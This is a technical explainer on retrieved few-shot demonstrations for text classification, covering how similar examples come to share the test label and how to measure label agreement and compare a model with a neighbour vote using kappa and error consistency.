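# Label shortcuts in retrieved few-shot examples: detecting and measuring accuracy that comes from demonstrations sharing the test answer

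## How retrieved examples come to share the test answer

In-context learning means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task in its prompt. For classification, each example is a text with its label, and the model then labels a new text without any change to its parameters. The technique became widely known with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, and is now a common way to annotate text. For instance, political scientists use it to code news reports and party manifestos.

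Demonstrations are the worked examples in the prompt. The query is the text to be labelled, and the pool is the labelled collection that supplies the demonstrations. A text's gold label is the one counted as correct in scoring. Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction and no demonstrations.

The prediction rule is short. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, write it roughly like this:

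ŷ = argmax over y in Y of P(y | C, x_q), where C = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k)}

Here x_q is the query, C holds the k demonstrations and Y is the set of permitted labels. The model assigns each label a probability given the whole prompt, and the most probable label is the prediction. When a label has several tokens (the word fragments a model works in), *Multilingual Few-Shot Learning via Language Model Retrieval* (Winata, Huang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. Other systems let the model write its answer freely and extract the label from the text. Either way, the prediction is conditioned on both the demonstrations' texts and their labels, and the rule doesn't specify how much the model uses each.

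### Top-k retrieval

The simplest way to fill C is to draw demonstrations from the pool at random, and early users of GPT-3 did that. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, found the results unstable. In five trials with different random demonstrations on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy ran from 86.9% to 95.8%. They then tried choosing by distance. On 100 factual questions, the ten training questions nearest to each query gave 46% exactly correct answers, and the ten farthest gave 31%. So they proposed always taking the nearest, a method they named KATE and which most people would now call top-k retrieval:

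1. Embed. A text encoder turns every pool text, and the query, into a vector of some hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors.
2. Rank. Compute the similarity between the query's vector u and each pool vector v, usually the cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and sort the pool by it.
3. Insert. Put the top k texts into the prompt, each with its label.
4. Predict. Add the query and apply the rule above.

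With three demonstrations per query on IMDB film reviews, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from an average of 88.0% with random demonstrations to 92.0%. It also removed the variation caused by random sampling, since the same query always retrieves the same demonstrations. The method needs no training, and one pass over the pool produces all the embeddings. These advantages have kept it in use. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) calls nearest-neighbour selection the most common unsupervised baseline for images, and *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) applies KATE to medical records. However, the nearest examples are not always the most useful. Song and colleagues raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points on two small models by re-ranking the top 20 neighbours with a second model that judged their usefulness.

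Step 2 compares only inputs. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which used top-k retrieval to annotate political texts, attaches the labels only after the search has finished. The search therefore doesn't leak the answer, provided that the pool contains no copy of the query. This needs checking, because Winata and colleagues found test items duplicated in the training data of all five datasets they used, and removed the copies from the pool. If the demonstrations still carry the query's gold label, the reason is how labels are distributed among similar texts.

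### When similar texts share a label

Nearest-neighbour classification, a method much older than language models, assumes that nearby examples usually belong to the same class. Top-k retrieval also selects nearby examples, so where this assumption holds, the retrieved examples will usually share the test answer, whether or not the user wants them to.

When labels are topic-like, similar texts usually share a label, because the words that make them similar largely determine the label. Winata and colleagues give an example from TREC, a set of questions labelled by the kind of answer they call for. The query is "What continent is Argentina on?", labelled "location". Its first, third and fourth nearest neighbours are also labelled "location". They ask what continent Bolivia is on, which country Mount Everest is in, and which continent is the highest. The second nearest, "What is spaceball played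 on?", is labelled "description" and was presumably retrieved because of its similar wording.

A retriever can also learn to match labels. Some systems train the encoder on feedback from the language model. They try each candidate demonstration in a prompt, measure how probable it makes the correct output for a training item, and pull the best candidate closer to that item in the embedding space. Candidates with the right label tend to score well, so this training can in effect teach the retriever to predict the answer before the language model gets the prompt. In *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a retriever trained this way picks demonstrations whose outputs match the query's more often than untrained similarity does, most clearly in classification.

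Retrieved examples are less likely to share the test answer when the label depends on something other than the text's topic. If the task is to sort emails to a housing office by whether the writer expects a reply, an encoder will group emails about leaks together and emails about rent together, and each group will contain both labels.

In natural language inference, similar items can have different answers. The task is to say whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and one premise can have hypotheses of all three kinds. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) notes that in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, each premise comes with three hypotheses, and that a sentence's nearest neighbour is often another sentence from the same group. Two neighbouring items may therefore share a premise but differ in their answer. Retrieval can still help. In *Topic Coverage-based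 Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, by Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.4% on MultiNLI with random demonstrations and 66.3% with the nearest ones. We can't tell from these scores whether the improvement came from the demonstrations' labels or from their closer texts.

Negation causes a different problem for retrieval, because a demonstration with the query's wording and the opposite verdict can rank first. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), share their topic and nearly all their words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless words added and 0.98 to a version with a negation. Such cases are a practical risk for retrieval, but they don't show that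 embeddings cannot represent negation at all. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually negate a sentence by changing a word and keeping the rest, whereas a faithful restatement may share hardly any words with the original, so comparing the two tests wording as much as meaning.

On sentiment more generally, the evidence conflicts. Winata and colleagues found that on SST-2 the farthest demonstrations beat the nearest with both of their language models. They concluded that similar sentences there need not share a label, but allowed that their encoder might be to blame. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), using a different encoder in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, say that a positive query's top demonstrations are all likely to be positive. In older GPT-3 experiments on IMDB, a plain vote over the neighbours' labels scored 50.2%, which is chance, with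 a general-purpose encoder and 92.5% with one trained on sentiment, so the encoder looks like the better explanation. Whether neighbours share labels therefore depends on the pool and the encoder as well as the task.

### Seven of eight

Suppose a hotel wants its reviews sorted into positive and negative, and the query is "Small room, but spotless, and the staff could not have been kinder." With k = 8, retrieval might return these:

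| Rank | Demonstration | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The room was tiny but very clean, and reception was lovely. | positive |
| 2 | Spotless bathroom and the kindest staff we have met. | positive |
| 3 | Bit cramped. The staff made up for it. | positive |
| 4 | Small room, dirty sheets, and nobody at the desk cared. | negative |
| 5 | Friendly people, clean rooms, would come back. | positive |
| 6 | Everything gleamed and the porter was a delight. | positive |
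| 7 | Compact but comfortable, with helpful staff. | positive |
| 8 | Clean, quiet and well run. | positive |

The query contains one complaint and two compliments, so someone who reads it without seeing the labels will answer "positive". Someone who sees only the eight labels will find that seven are "positive" and give the same answer. The gold label is positive, so both are right. They would have the same accuracy on a thousand queries like this one, so accuracy alone can't show which method was used. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on tabular data, giving language models and a vote the same eight neighbours. Where all eight labels agreed, the models and the vote had nearly the same accuracy.

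Either of two changes makes the reader and the counter give different answers. The first is to swap every label while keeping the query and the eight texts, so that seven labels are now "negative". This flips the counter's answer but not the reader's. The second is to keep the labels and change the query to "Small room, anything but spotless, and the staff could hardly have been less kind." Retrieval may well return much the same eight neighbours, in which case the reader now answers "negative" and the counter still answers "positive", which is now wrong.

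In practice, retrieved demonstrations can carry many different labels. Mishra and colleagues reproduce a complete prompt for a sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its eight demonstrations carry six different labels. The gold label, market regulation, appears once, at rank four, and two other labels are the most common, with two demonstrations each. The model they tested, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, answered "economic growth", which was the label of the nearest demonstration. We can't tell from one output whether the model copied that label or inferred it from the sentence's opening words about an improving economy.

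### What counts as a label shortcut

The label shortcut is reliance on the labels of similar demonstrations in place of working out the query's own label. To make that testable, write f(x_q; x₁, …, x_k; y₁, …, y_k) for the label the model predicts. The prediction depends on the demonstration labels if some other assignment y′₁, …, y′_k gives

f(x_q; x₁, …, x_k; y′₁, …, y′_k) ≠ f(x_q; x₁, …, x_k; y₁, …, y_k)

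while the query, the demonstration texts, their order and the instructions all stay fixed. This is a claim about what would happen under a change, so ordinary outputs cannot establish it, however many of them one collects.

Accuracy can depend heavily on how many labels the experimenter changes. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a simple choice between "dog" and "cat" with eight demonstrations. Accuracy was 42% when seven of them carried the label opposite to the right answer, and zero when all eight did.

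The definition also covers more than counting labels. A model might follow swapped labels because it has read the texts and worked out that "positive" now means a bad review. Depending on the demonstrations' labels is also not an error in itself. If reviews close to a given review share its label nine times in ten, their labels are good evidence for classifying it. The word "shortcut" becomes a criticism when someone takes the accuracy as proof that the model applied a definition or understood the text, or when the system is used on queries whose neighbours have a different label.

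The literature has no single name for this, and the terms in use refer to different things. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) use "copying effect" for a model's tendency to predict the labels of demonstrations that closely resemble the query. Long and colleagues use "label consistency" for a property of the retrieved set, namely whether its labels match the query's, and ask whether the model follows the majority label. Elsewhere, "majority vote" refers to a classifier that returns the most frequent label among the demonstrations. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) uses "demonstration shortcut" for almost the opposite of copying, where the model relies on its prior reading of the demonstration texts and neglects their labels.

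### Three questions for an auditor

Anyone auditing such a system needs to separate three questions. The first is whether the demonstrations contain the right labels. This depends on the pool and the encoder, and an auditor can check it by counting, without running the language model. In the hotel example, the label agreement, which is the share of demonstrations that carry the gold label, is 7/8. The second question is whether the model follows the labels, which the auditor can test by changing them and watching the predictions. The third is whether the score depends on the model following the labels, which requires a comparison with the same model's score when it cannot use them.

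Demonstrations can contain correct labels without the model making much use of them. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), a much-cited study that did not choose demonstrations for their similarity to the query, found that replacing their labels with random ones barely lowered performance. The models had therefore made little use of the correct labels.

The third question can also have a different answer from the other two. Mishra and colleagues had Mistral sort news reports of American protests using written category definitions and ten retrieved demonstrations. The gold label was among the ten for 95.8% of test reports. When they swapped the labels "protest" and "rally" in the demonstrations, 44% of the predictions that had used either label switched to the other. Yet adding the demonstrations to the definitions had raised the weighted F1 score, an accuracy-like measure between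 0 and 1, only from 0.658 to 0.677, and had slightly lowered the score of a larger Llama model. Whether Mistral's score depends on the labels is therefore a matter of which comparison is used. Removing the demonstrations lowers the score by about 0.02, while keeping them but swapping the two labels lowers it by 0.16.

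## Measuring how often the retrieved examples carry the right label

The auditor takes queries with gold labels, removes any copies of them from the pool, runs the retriever exactly as the system will run it, and counts how many of the retrieved examples have the same label as the query. If no labelled test set exists, each item in the pool can serve as a query, as long as the search excludes that item from its own results.

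### Four counts and their chance levels

Write y_q for the query's gold label and y₁, …, y_k for the labels of its demonstrations. Label agreement, which was 7/8 in the hotel example, is then:

A(q) = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y_q]

Here 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The modal label's share is the share of demonstrations that carry the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct:

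M(q) = max over c of (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = c]

The auditor averages both over all queries. The auditor also computes the unanimous share, which is the fraction of queries with M(q) = 1, and the vote-correct share, which is the fraction whose modal label is the gold label. The vote needs a rule for ties, and the example below uses the label of the nearest tied demonstration. M(q) doesn't involve the gold label, so an auditor can also track it on live, unlabelled queries. It measures how one-sided the vote was, which is useful when comparing a model with a vote over the same neighbours, as Mishra and colleagues did.

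None of these figures means much until one knows what random selection would give. If class c makes up a fraction p_c of both the pool and the queries, the average agreement under random selection is

Σ_c p_c²

because a query belongs to class c with probability p_c, and a random demonstration belongs to the same class with probability p_c again. If the queries have a different class mix, r_c, the chance level is Σ_c r_c·p_c. The number of demonstrations makes no difference to it.

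It does affect the other three. Random demonstrations are unanimous with probability Σ_c p_c^k. For the modal share and the vote, the easiest method is to draw k random pool items for every query, repeat this a few hundred times, and average the results. The modal share is high even under random selection. With two equally frequent labels and k = 4, it averages 0.69, while agreement averages 0.50.

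### Five queries

Suppose a bicycle shop sorts its messages into "repair", "order" and "refund", and these make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its pool. Retrieval with k = 4 gives the following for five queries:

| Query | Gold label | Demonstration labels, nearest first | A(q) | M(q) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repair | repair, repair, repair, repair | 1.00 | 1.00 | repair, correct |
| 2 | order | order, order, repair, order | 0.75 | 0.75 | order, correct |
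| 3 | refund | order, order, refund, order | 0.25 | 0.75 | order, wrong |
| 4 | repair | repair, order, order, repair | 0.50 | 0.50 | repair on the tie rule, correct |
| 5 | order | refund, refund, refund, refund | 0.00 | 1.00 | refund, wrong |

Average agreement is 2.50/5 = 0.50. Two of the five queries are repairs, two are orders and one is a refund, so the chance level is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Retrieval therefore beats random selection, though not by much. The average modal share is 0.80. The demonstrations are unanimous for two of the five queries (0.40), compared with a chance level of 0.5⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.07. The vote is correct for three of the five queries.

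Unanimity needs a separate count from agreement because a query's demonstrations can all share a label that is wrong for the query. This happens in query 5, perhaps because a customer mentioned an old refund while placing a new order. Queries 3 and 5 form the mismatch set, the queries whose neighbour vote is wrong. An auditor should list these queries, since a model that follows the labels will lose accuracy on them.

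The average also doesn't show how agreement varies across queries. An average of 0.50 could mean that every query has two matching demonstrations out of four, or that half the queries have four and the other half have none. A model that follows the demonstrations' labels would behave very differently in these two cases, so it is better to report the full distribution of A(q) for each class.

### What moves the figures

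Raising k brings in more distant items, so average agreement usually falls. If the prompt held the entire pool, agreement would equal the chance level. Unanimity falls faster than average agreement. If each demonstration matched the gold label independently with probability 0.9, all of them would match for 66% of queries at k = 4, 43% at k = 8 and 19% at k = 16. The real decline is usually slower, because some queries lie deep inside their class and others near its edge. A rare class can also run out of examples. If the pool contains three refund messages, agreement for a refund query cannot exceed 3/8 at k = 8. The vote may still improve as k grows, because a single neighbour from another class no longer decides it.

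The embedding model matters as much as any other factor, as the two encoders on IMDB reviews showed. Authors often describe the result without giving figures. Long and colleagues, for instance, say only that the majority label among five retrieved demonstrations often matches the gold label. In *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025) report that a vote among eight neighbours, retrieved with a general-purpose sentence encoder, was correct for 91.7% of queries on AG News (news articles in four topics), 87.3% on SST-2, 76.8% on TREC and 42.6% on SST-5.

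SST-5 uses mostly the same film-review sentences as SST-2, but grades them in five steps from very negative to very positive. A neighbour with the same sentiment may have a different grade, so finer labels reduce agreement even when the texts hardly change. They also reduce the chance level, which is 1/C for C equally frequent classes. This is 0.5 for two classes and under 0.007 for the 150 classes of CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. An agreement of 0.4 would therefore be below chance with two classes and far above chance with 150.

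Class imbalance can make average agreement look high even when retrieval adds little. If 90% of the pool and 90% of the queries are "not urgent", random selection already gives an average agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a retriever that reaches 0.85 has added very little. The average also barely reflects agreement on the urgent messages, for which random demonstrations would match one time in ten.

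Agreement normally rises with the size of the pool, because a larger pool contains closer neighbours, but only up to a limit. Suppose people would label texts of a certain kind "positive" 80% of the time and "negative" 20%. The labels of even very close neighbours will vary in the same proportions, so agreement for such texts tends towards 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is the chance formula again, with the class frequencies around the query in place of those of the whole pool. Ambiguous texts and careless annotation therefore limit agreement, however large the pool is.

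### Retrievers trained on a model's answers

So far the retriever has compared only texts. Other methods raise agreement by design, though not all of them set out to do so. The best known is EPR, short for efficient prompt retriever, which Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, train on a language model's feedback:

1. For each training pair (x, y), fetch 50 candidate demonstrations whose outputs resemble y. The search uses BM25, a standard ranking by shared words.
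2. Place each candidate e alone in a prompt before x, and record the probability P(y | e, x) that a language model gives to the correct output.
3. Mark the five candidates with the highest probability as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
4. Train one encoder for inputs and another for candidates, so that x ends up close to its positives and far from its negatives.
5. At test time, encode the query and take the candidates with the largest inner product.

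The correct output y is used only during training, in steps 1 and 2, so the test answer doesn't leak. But the second encoder reads each candidate's output along with its input, and training favors candidates that make the right answer probable. EPR was built for semantic parsing, which turns a request such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal command. On three such datasets it beat the best earlier retriever by 2.9 to 7.2 points. Hardly any two commands in these datasets are identical, so label agreement is not a natural measure, and a demonstration with a similar command mostly shows the model which structure to use. In classification, however, the most helpful demonstration may be one whose label is the test answer.

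In the study described earlier, Liu and colleagues used EPR as the retriever. They compared its selections on ten datasets with random ones, with BM25's and with the nearest neighbours under BERT, a widely used text encoder. For classification tasks, they counted exact label matches. EPR's selections were closer in output to the test case than those of all three other methods, and the result held when they trained the retriever on other language models. They report only differences between methods, so we don't know how often the labels matched. They attribute the result to step 3, where positives share the training item's output more often than negatives do, so the retriever learns to implicitly predict the query's output.

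If that is right, the language model's feedback should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT as a classifier on the pool's labels and used its embeddings for retrieval. With GPT-Neo, an older model of 2.7 billion parameters, average accuracy over five classification tasks was 47.9% with plain BERT neighbours, 55.7% with EPR and 61.1% with the label-trained encoder. The largest gain over plain neighbours, from 60.9% to 85.1%, came on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question and similar texts often have different labels. The advantage did not fully carry over to stronger models. With GPT-3.5 and 20 demonstrations, the label-trained encoder averaged 63.3% on four tasks, ahead of EPR at 62.6% but behind plain neighbours at 64.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the retriever's implicit predictions were sometimes wrong where GPT-3.5 alone would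 have been right.

### TopK-SD: moving each example towards its class

Chen and colleagues make agreement the explicit aim. Their method, TopK-SD ("TopK with synthetic data"), needs no training. It changes the embeddings before the search:

1. Compute a centre U_c for each class, the mean of the embeddings V_i of all pool items labelled c.
2. Move every pool item towards its own class centre: W_i = λV_i + (1 − λ)U_{y_i}, with λ between 0 and 1.
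3. The query has no label, so move it towards U, the mean of all the class centres: W_q = λV_q + (1 − λ)U.
4. Retrieve the k nearest items using W in place of V.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary top-k retrieval. At λ = 0 every query becomes the same point U and retrieves the same class, and the vote is then correct for 25.0% of queries on the four topics of AG News. In between, expanding the inner product shows how the method works:

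W_q · W_i = λ²(V_q · V_i) + λ(1 − λ)(V_q · U_{y_i}) + terms that don't depend on V_q

The first term is the usual similarity between the query and the candidate. The second is the similarity between the query and the centre of the candidate's class. Assigning a text to the class with the nearest centre is a simple form of classification, so TopK-SD adds a classifier's scores to the ranking.

On TREC, agreement peaked at λ = 0.6, where it was more than ten points above plain retrieval for most values of k. With eight demonstrations, the vote-correct share rose from 76.8% to 84.6% on TREC and from 87.3% to 90.6% on SST-2, but slipped from 91.7% to 91.3% on AG News, where it was already high. The gains in the language models' accuracy were smaller. Over nine datasets, the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 79.8% to 81.1%, but Chen and colleagues had tried ten values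 of λ on each dataset and kept the most accurate, which inflates the gain. The results with λ fixed at 0.7 are less affected by this selection, and there three other models gained an average of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why agreement should help. They borrow from label propagation, a technique that spreads known labels to similar unlabelled items. In their account each demonstration evokes a latent concept θᵢ, meaning a way of mapping texts to labels that the model learned in training, and the model combines these with the query's own concept θ₀:

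θ = Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ + ε, for i from 0 to k

The weights sᵢ depend on similarity, position and so on, and ε is an error. They then assume that the mapping from texts to labels is smooth, so that two labels can differ by at most L times the distance between their texts. From this they derive

|y − Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ| ≤ L‖ε‖ + a term that shrinks as the demonstrations get closer to the query

where y is the gold label and y₀ the label the model would first give the query. The left side is small when the demonstrations' labels match the gold label, and Chen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations should be both similar to the query and consistent with it in label.

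Its smoothness assumption is the easiest part to test. The sentence about grants and its negation, mentioned earlier, had a cosine similarity of 0.98, which puts vectors of length 1 about 0.2 apart. If a task labels one of them 0 and the other 1, L must be at least 5, and closer pairs with different labels require a larger L. A large L makes the bound loose, so the argument is weakest on tasks where similar texts have different labels. Results on such tasks are uneven. With λ at 0.7, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 1.2 points on one model and fell by 0.9 and 2.2 on the other two, but accuracy on QNLI rose on all three.

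A more serious problem is that the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error. If the labels disagree with the gold label, ε cannot be too small, which is a reason to avoid mismatched labels. If they agree, the bound drops to about zero, but the error may still be large.

The derivation also leaves the weights unspecified. Chen and colleagues say that sᵢ is hard to characterize and instead use the plain share of matching labels, which treats all the demonstrations alike. The derivation doesn't limit s₀, the weight of the model's own first answer, either. If s₀ is close to 1, the demonstrations' labels hardly matter. Chen and colleagues do find that accuracy rises with agreement, but this correlation could arise even with s₀ close to 1, because queries whose neighbours all agree tend to be typical members of their class and so easier to classify by any method.

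### When a classifier chooses the demonstrations

TopK + L2D, from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Select*, goes further and trains a classifier for the purpose. Top-k retrieval first supplies 30 candidates. RoBERTa, a small text encoder fine-tuned on the pool's labels, then predicts a probability for every label, both for the query and for each candidate. The method compares the two distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. Each candidate's final score is

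α · similarity + (1 − α) · (1 − D), with α = 0.5

and the eight highest-scoring candidates go into the prompt.

The second term can easily outweigh the first. Suppose the classifier gives a query a 90% probability of being positive. A candidate with the same prediction and a cosine similarity of 0.80 scores 0.90. A closer candidate, with a similarity of 0.90 but a 90% probability of being negative, has D = 0.53 and scores only 0.68. The method therefore favours examples that fit the classifier's prediction for the query. When that prediction is wrong, the method will tend to select demonstrations that share the wrong label, so unanimity can rise while agreement falls.

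On seven tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TopK + L2D averaged 84.0%, against 81.6% for plain top-k. But the small classifiers used to select the examples were often more accurate than the language models prompted with those examples. On four of the tasks, RoBERTa alone averaged 84.0%, while Gemma 2 and Phi-3 averaged 79.3% and 79.8% with the examples it selected. DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, averaged 86.7% alone, and both language models averaged about 80% with its selections. In these cases the small classifier had done much of the classification before the prompt was built, and accuracy fell when the language model gave the final answer.

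*Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explicitly selects examples for their probability of sharing the query's label. It trains a logistic regression on pairs of pool items to predict whether they share a label, using their word similarity and length ratio, and then chooses the five candidates most likely to share the query's label. If p_i is the probability that candidate i matches, the expected number of matches is the sum of p_i over the chosen candidates, so choosing the largest values maximizes it. The length ratio received a weight near zero, so the ranking was almost identical to ranking by word similarity alone. That explains why the training raised accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.3% on banking enquiries.

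To relate matches to accuracy, Wang and Jia assume that a model answers correctly whenever at least one demonstration has the right label. If matches are independent and demonstration i matches with probability p_i, the model succeeds with probability 1 − Π(1 − p_i). They call this a stylized abstraction, and it predicts real models' accuracy poorly. On Mishra and colleagues' protest reports, the gold label was nearly always among the demonstrations, yet Mistral still made many errors. Conversely, on CLINC150, which Wang and Jia tested, five random demonstrations would include the right label for only about 3% of queries if the 150 classes were equally frequent. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 91.6% with random demonstrations and 84.6% with selected ones. High agreement is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for high accuracy, and it is not in itself a fault.

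A selection method can also use labels even if its objective doesn't mention them. The re-ranking model of Song and colleagues is given each candidate's label when it judges usefulness, and a model that judges well may well favour candidates with the label it would predict for the query. On TREC, re-ranking raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.4% to 92.0% with four demonstrations. This gain is consistent with that explanation, but Song and colleagues measured the usefulness of the replacements, not their labels. Counting the demonstrations that share the query's label before and after re-ranking would show whether agreement rose. For any selector that has learned from the pool's labels, the count should use queries held out from its training, because agreement on its training items will look too high.

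## Comparing the model with a vote over the same labels

When most demonstrations carry the query's gold label, a rule can classify the query well without using its text. The neighbour vote does this by returning the most common label among the demonstrations. The vote takes almost no extra computation because the retriever has already found the neighbours, and its score shows how well the demonstration labels alone predict the gold label. The vote must use exactly the demonstrations in the model's prompt. Otherwise, a difference between the two scores could come from the choice of neighbours.

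### Counting the votes

The unweighted vote is

ŷ_vote = argmax over c of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = c]

and the weighted vote gives closer demonstrations more influence:

ŷ_vote = argmax over c of Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = c]

The weight wᵢ can be the similarity sᵢ itself. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) used e^(sᵢ) for images. Wang and colleagues used 1/dᵢ for table rows, where dᵢ is the row's distance from the query.

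The choice of voting rule can decide close cases. Suppose the demonstrations for the bicycle shop's fourth query, labelled "repair", "order", "order" and "repair", have similarities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60. The unweighted vote is tied, and the earlier rule of taking the nearest tied demonstration's label gives "repair". Mishra and colleagues break ties by summed similarity, which gives "order" by 1.59 to 1.55. Exponential weights also give "order", by 4.43 to 4.41. Inverse distance, with dᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, gives "repair" by 22.5 to 9.8, because the nearest message outweighs the other three together. An auditor should therefore fix the rule before seeing any results. The choice usually matters less over a whole test set. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tried both kinds of vote on six text datasets, and with ten neighbours the accuracies differed by at most 0.03.

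The vote cannot return a label that is missing from the demonstrations. One of Mishra and colleagues' datasets consists of sentences from party platforms, with 49 possible labels. For 16.5% of its test sentences, none of the eight demonstrations had the gold label, so no vote over them can score above 83.5%. This limit does not apply to a model that knows the full list of labels, because it can choose a label that none of the demonstrations has.

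### Three comparisons

Accuracy comes first, and since both methods answer the same queries, the comparison should be paired. Let B be the share of queries that only the model gets right and H the share that only the vote gets right. Then

accuracy of the model − accuracy of the vote = B − H

Queries that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. A small difference can therefore hide a large B and a large H.

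Next comes agreement, meaning how often the two give the same label, right or wrong. Some agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement and p_exp is the agreement expected if each method kept its own label frequencies but answered independently of the other. Suppose the model and the vote label 100 hotel reviews like this:

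| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote: positive | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Vote: negative | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model and the vote agree on 60 + 20 reviews, so p_obs = 0.80. Each outputs "positive" 70% of the time, so p_exp = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" under a common convention, which *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) follows.

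Kappa's correction for chance agreement is largest when one label dominates, because two methods that both choose that label nearly every time will agree on most texts even if they have nothing else in common. In Implicit Prompts, one of Narnoli and Surdeanu's datasets, the task is to decide whether a text is offensive, and most of the texts are. With ten demonstrations, the language model GPT-4o-mini and the vote gave the same label about 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33.

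The last comparison looks only at the mismatch set, where the vote is wrong, and asks how often the model repeats the error:

E = (queries where model = vote ≠ gold) / (queries where vote ≠ gold)

Interpreting E also requires a chance level. If the model's errors were unrelated to the vote's, E in a two-label task would equal the model's overall error rate. With more labels it would usually be lower, because the model and the vote can both be wrong but choose different labels.

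Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a related measure, error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. For accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). It suits two-label tasks, but with more labels it counts two different wrong answers as a match, whereas E does not.

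All these figures are noisy on small test sets. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the queries with replacement, recomputing the figure each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

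### Equal accuracy, different answers

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with a vote over the labels of the same retrieved demonstrations, using between one and thirty per query. In one of their datasets, AuTexTification, the task is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. With ten demonstrations, the vote scored 0.59 and GPT-4o-mini 0.58, both slightly better than a coin toss. These similar scores are poor evidence that the model was voting, because the two gave the same answer for only about 56% of the texts (kappa 0.09), and only one of them was right on the other 44%. The published match rates and accuracies imply that the model repeated roughly 48% of the vote's errors, compared with the 42% expected if the errors were unrelated.

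A model and a vote with equal scores can also behave very similarly. Credit G, one of the 19 datasets that Wang and colleagues used, sorts credit applicants into good and bad risks. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the vote both scored 73.6%. B and H were both 4.8%, so the model and the vote disagreed on about one applicant in ten. The vote was wrong for 26.4% of all applicants and the model corrected it for only 4.8% of all applicants, so the model repeated 82% of the vote's errors, compared with the 26% expected if their errors were unrelated.

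Hard cases could explain this without any copying. If an applicant defaulted despite a record just like those of people who repaid, any method that uses the record will probably get the case wrong.

High agreement is even weaker evidence, because two accurate methods must agree often. Suppose two people independently label reviews, half of which are positive, and each person is right 90% of the time. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reviews and have a kappa of 0.64, but their error consistency is zero.

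On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the vote scored 0.88 with ten demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89, and the kappa between them was 0.87. If the topics were equally frequent and the errors unrelated, those accuracies would produce a kappa of about 0.72. The additional agreement reflects shared mistakes, which may come from copying, ambiguous articles or careless gold labelling.

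Klein and colleagues prove that if one classifier copies another's answer with probability p, and otherwise picks a label at random with the same frequencies, then kappa equals p. The result doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini on AG News, because the model can read the articles and so isn't guessing when it doesn't copy. Its kappa of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that it copied 87% of its answers.

Unequal accuracies also limit how high error consistency can go. If the vote's accuracy is 0.72 and the model's is 0.92, error consistency cannot exceed 0.37, even if the vote is wrong on every example the model gets wrong.

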